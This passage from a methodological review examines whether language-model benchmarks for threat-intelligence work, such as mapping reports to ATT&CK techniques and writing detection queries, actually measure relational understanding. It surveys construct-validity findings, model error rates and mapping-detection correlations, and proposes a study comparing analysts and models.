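A model that passed all these checks might still have a narrower ability than "understanding relations" implies. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability a test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

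Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely and measuring its parts separately. For catalogue relations, a workable definition might be the ability to judge from two entries' descriptions whether and why they are related, when nobody has stated the link. Remembering entry numbers and following an answer format are separate skills, so they need their own questions.

Kearns explains that scores should also agree with other measures of the same ability, and less with measures of different abilities. Scores on questions about described links should therefore correlate more strongly with scores on another relational task, such as matching detection rules to techniques, than with scores on a recall test. The audit by Berriche and colleagues covered too few models to show whether existing tests follow this pattern.

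### Errors from threat intelligence work

A valid test should also cover the mistakes that matter in practice. Meng and colleagues sorted the failures of general and security-trained models on threat-intelligence tasks into 15 types. Four of them involve relations directly, and each suggests a kind of question:

| Error | General models | Security models | A question that would test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
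| Assuming that things mentioned together are related | 4.6% | 3.5% | A bulletin lists five vulnerabilities. Which did the attacker use? |
| Treating an attack framework's order as cause and effect | 3.1% | 0.8% | A report contains no evidence of one stage. Did it happen? |
| Relying on memorised links | 2.9% | 18.1% | An attacker uses a well-known vulnerability in an unusual way. Which technique is this? |
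| Mishandling conflicting reports | 25.4% | 18.8% | Two reports disagree about whether a patch stopped an attack. What can one conclude? |

The first error is the clearest failure to understand a relation. A Microsoft bulletin listed many vulnerabilities in Windows, and a threat report cited one of them, PrintNightmare. GPT-5 wrongly inferred that the attackers had exploited every listed vulnerability in the same campaign.

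Security models relied on memorised links about six times as often as general models. One would expect this if training on catalogue links teaches a model particular pairs more than the reasons for them. The exact rates are less certain, because language models did most of the sorting and people checked only the cases where those models disagreed or changed their answers.

In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models listed the attack techniques they found in records of malware running in an isolated environment. All three missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, although it appeared in 21 of the 45 records. For ten other techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. A good test would therefore include pairs of records that differ only in whether the evidence for a technique is present.

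### Would a good score predict a good investigation?

No published study seems to have tested whether scores on catalogue relations predict success in investigations. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident response, makes the general objection that question-and-answer tests measure knowledge rather than the ability to investigate.

The closest evidence comes from CTI-REALM, in which an agent reads a threat report, maps it to ATT&CK techniques, searches logs and writes a query to detect the attack. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 of these tasks. Grok-4.6 wrote the best detection queries, with an F1 of 68%, but scored 49% on mapping techniques. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 70% on mapping and 44% on detection.

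Across the 23 models with the highest overall scores, mapping and detection scores have a correlation of 0.42 (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.71). Models that map techniques better tend to write somewhat better detections, but general ability could explain this. The mapping task also starts from a report instead of a catalogue entry, and writing a detection is only part of an investigation.

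Comparisons with human analysts are also scarce, apart from AttackSeqBench's small test of three experts. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three analysts accepted or rejected models' work but didn't do the tasks themselves. *CTI2TTP* (2026) gives an idea of the best score to expect when matching sentences to techniques. Treating one annotator's labels as the answer key for another's gave an average F1 of 78% on one dataset and 81% on another. That is much higher than the 54% in AnnoCTR, perhaps partly because CTI2TTP's annotators had trained on shared examples.

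A study that filled both gaps could work as follows:

1. Recruit about 30 analysts with varied experience, and choose about 30 models of similar general strength from different developers.
2. Give them all the same question families and a recall test, first closed-book and then with the catalogues open.
3. Have them investigate the same ten unpublished incidents, with the same logs and search tools.
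4. For people and models separately, measure how well the relational scores predict success in the investigations after allowing for the recall scores.

A sample of about thirty gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Choosing models of similar strength keeps general ability from dominating the results. If the relational scores predicted success for analysts but not for models, the models would probably be answering the questions in some other way.

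An easier experiment could test whether poor knowledge of these relations causes a model to investigate poorly. Researchers would give the model the correct links between the relevant catalogue entries in a random half of the investigations, and nothing extra in the rest. If the links made no difference, the model's weakness would probably be in something else, such as searching the logs or keeping track of the evidence, and improving its knowledge of the relations would be unlikely to help.
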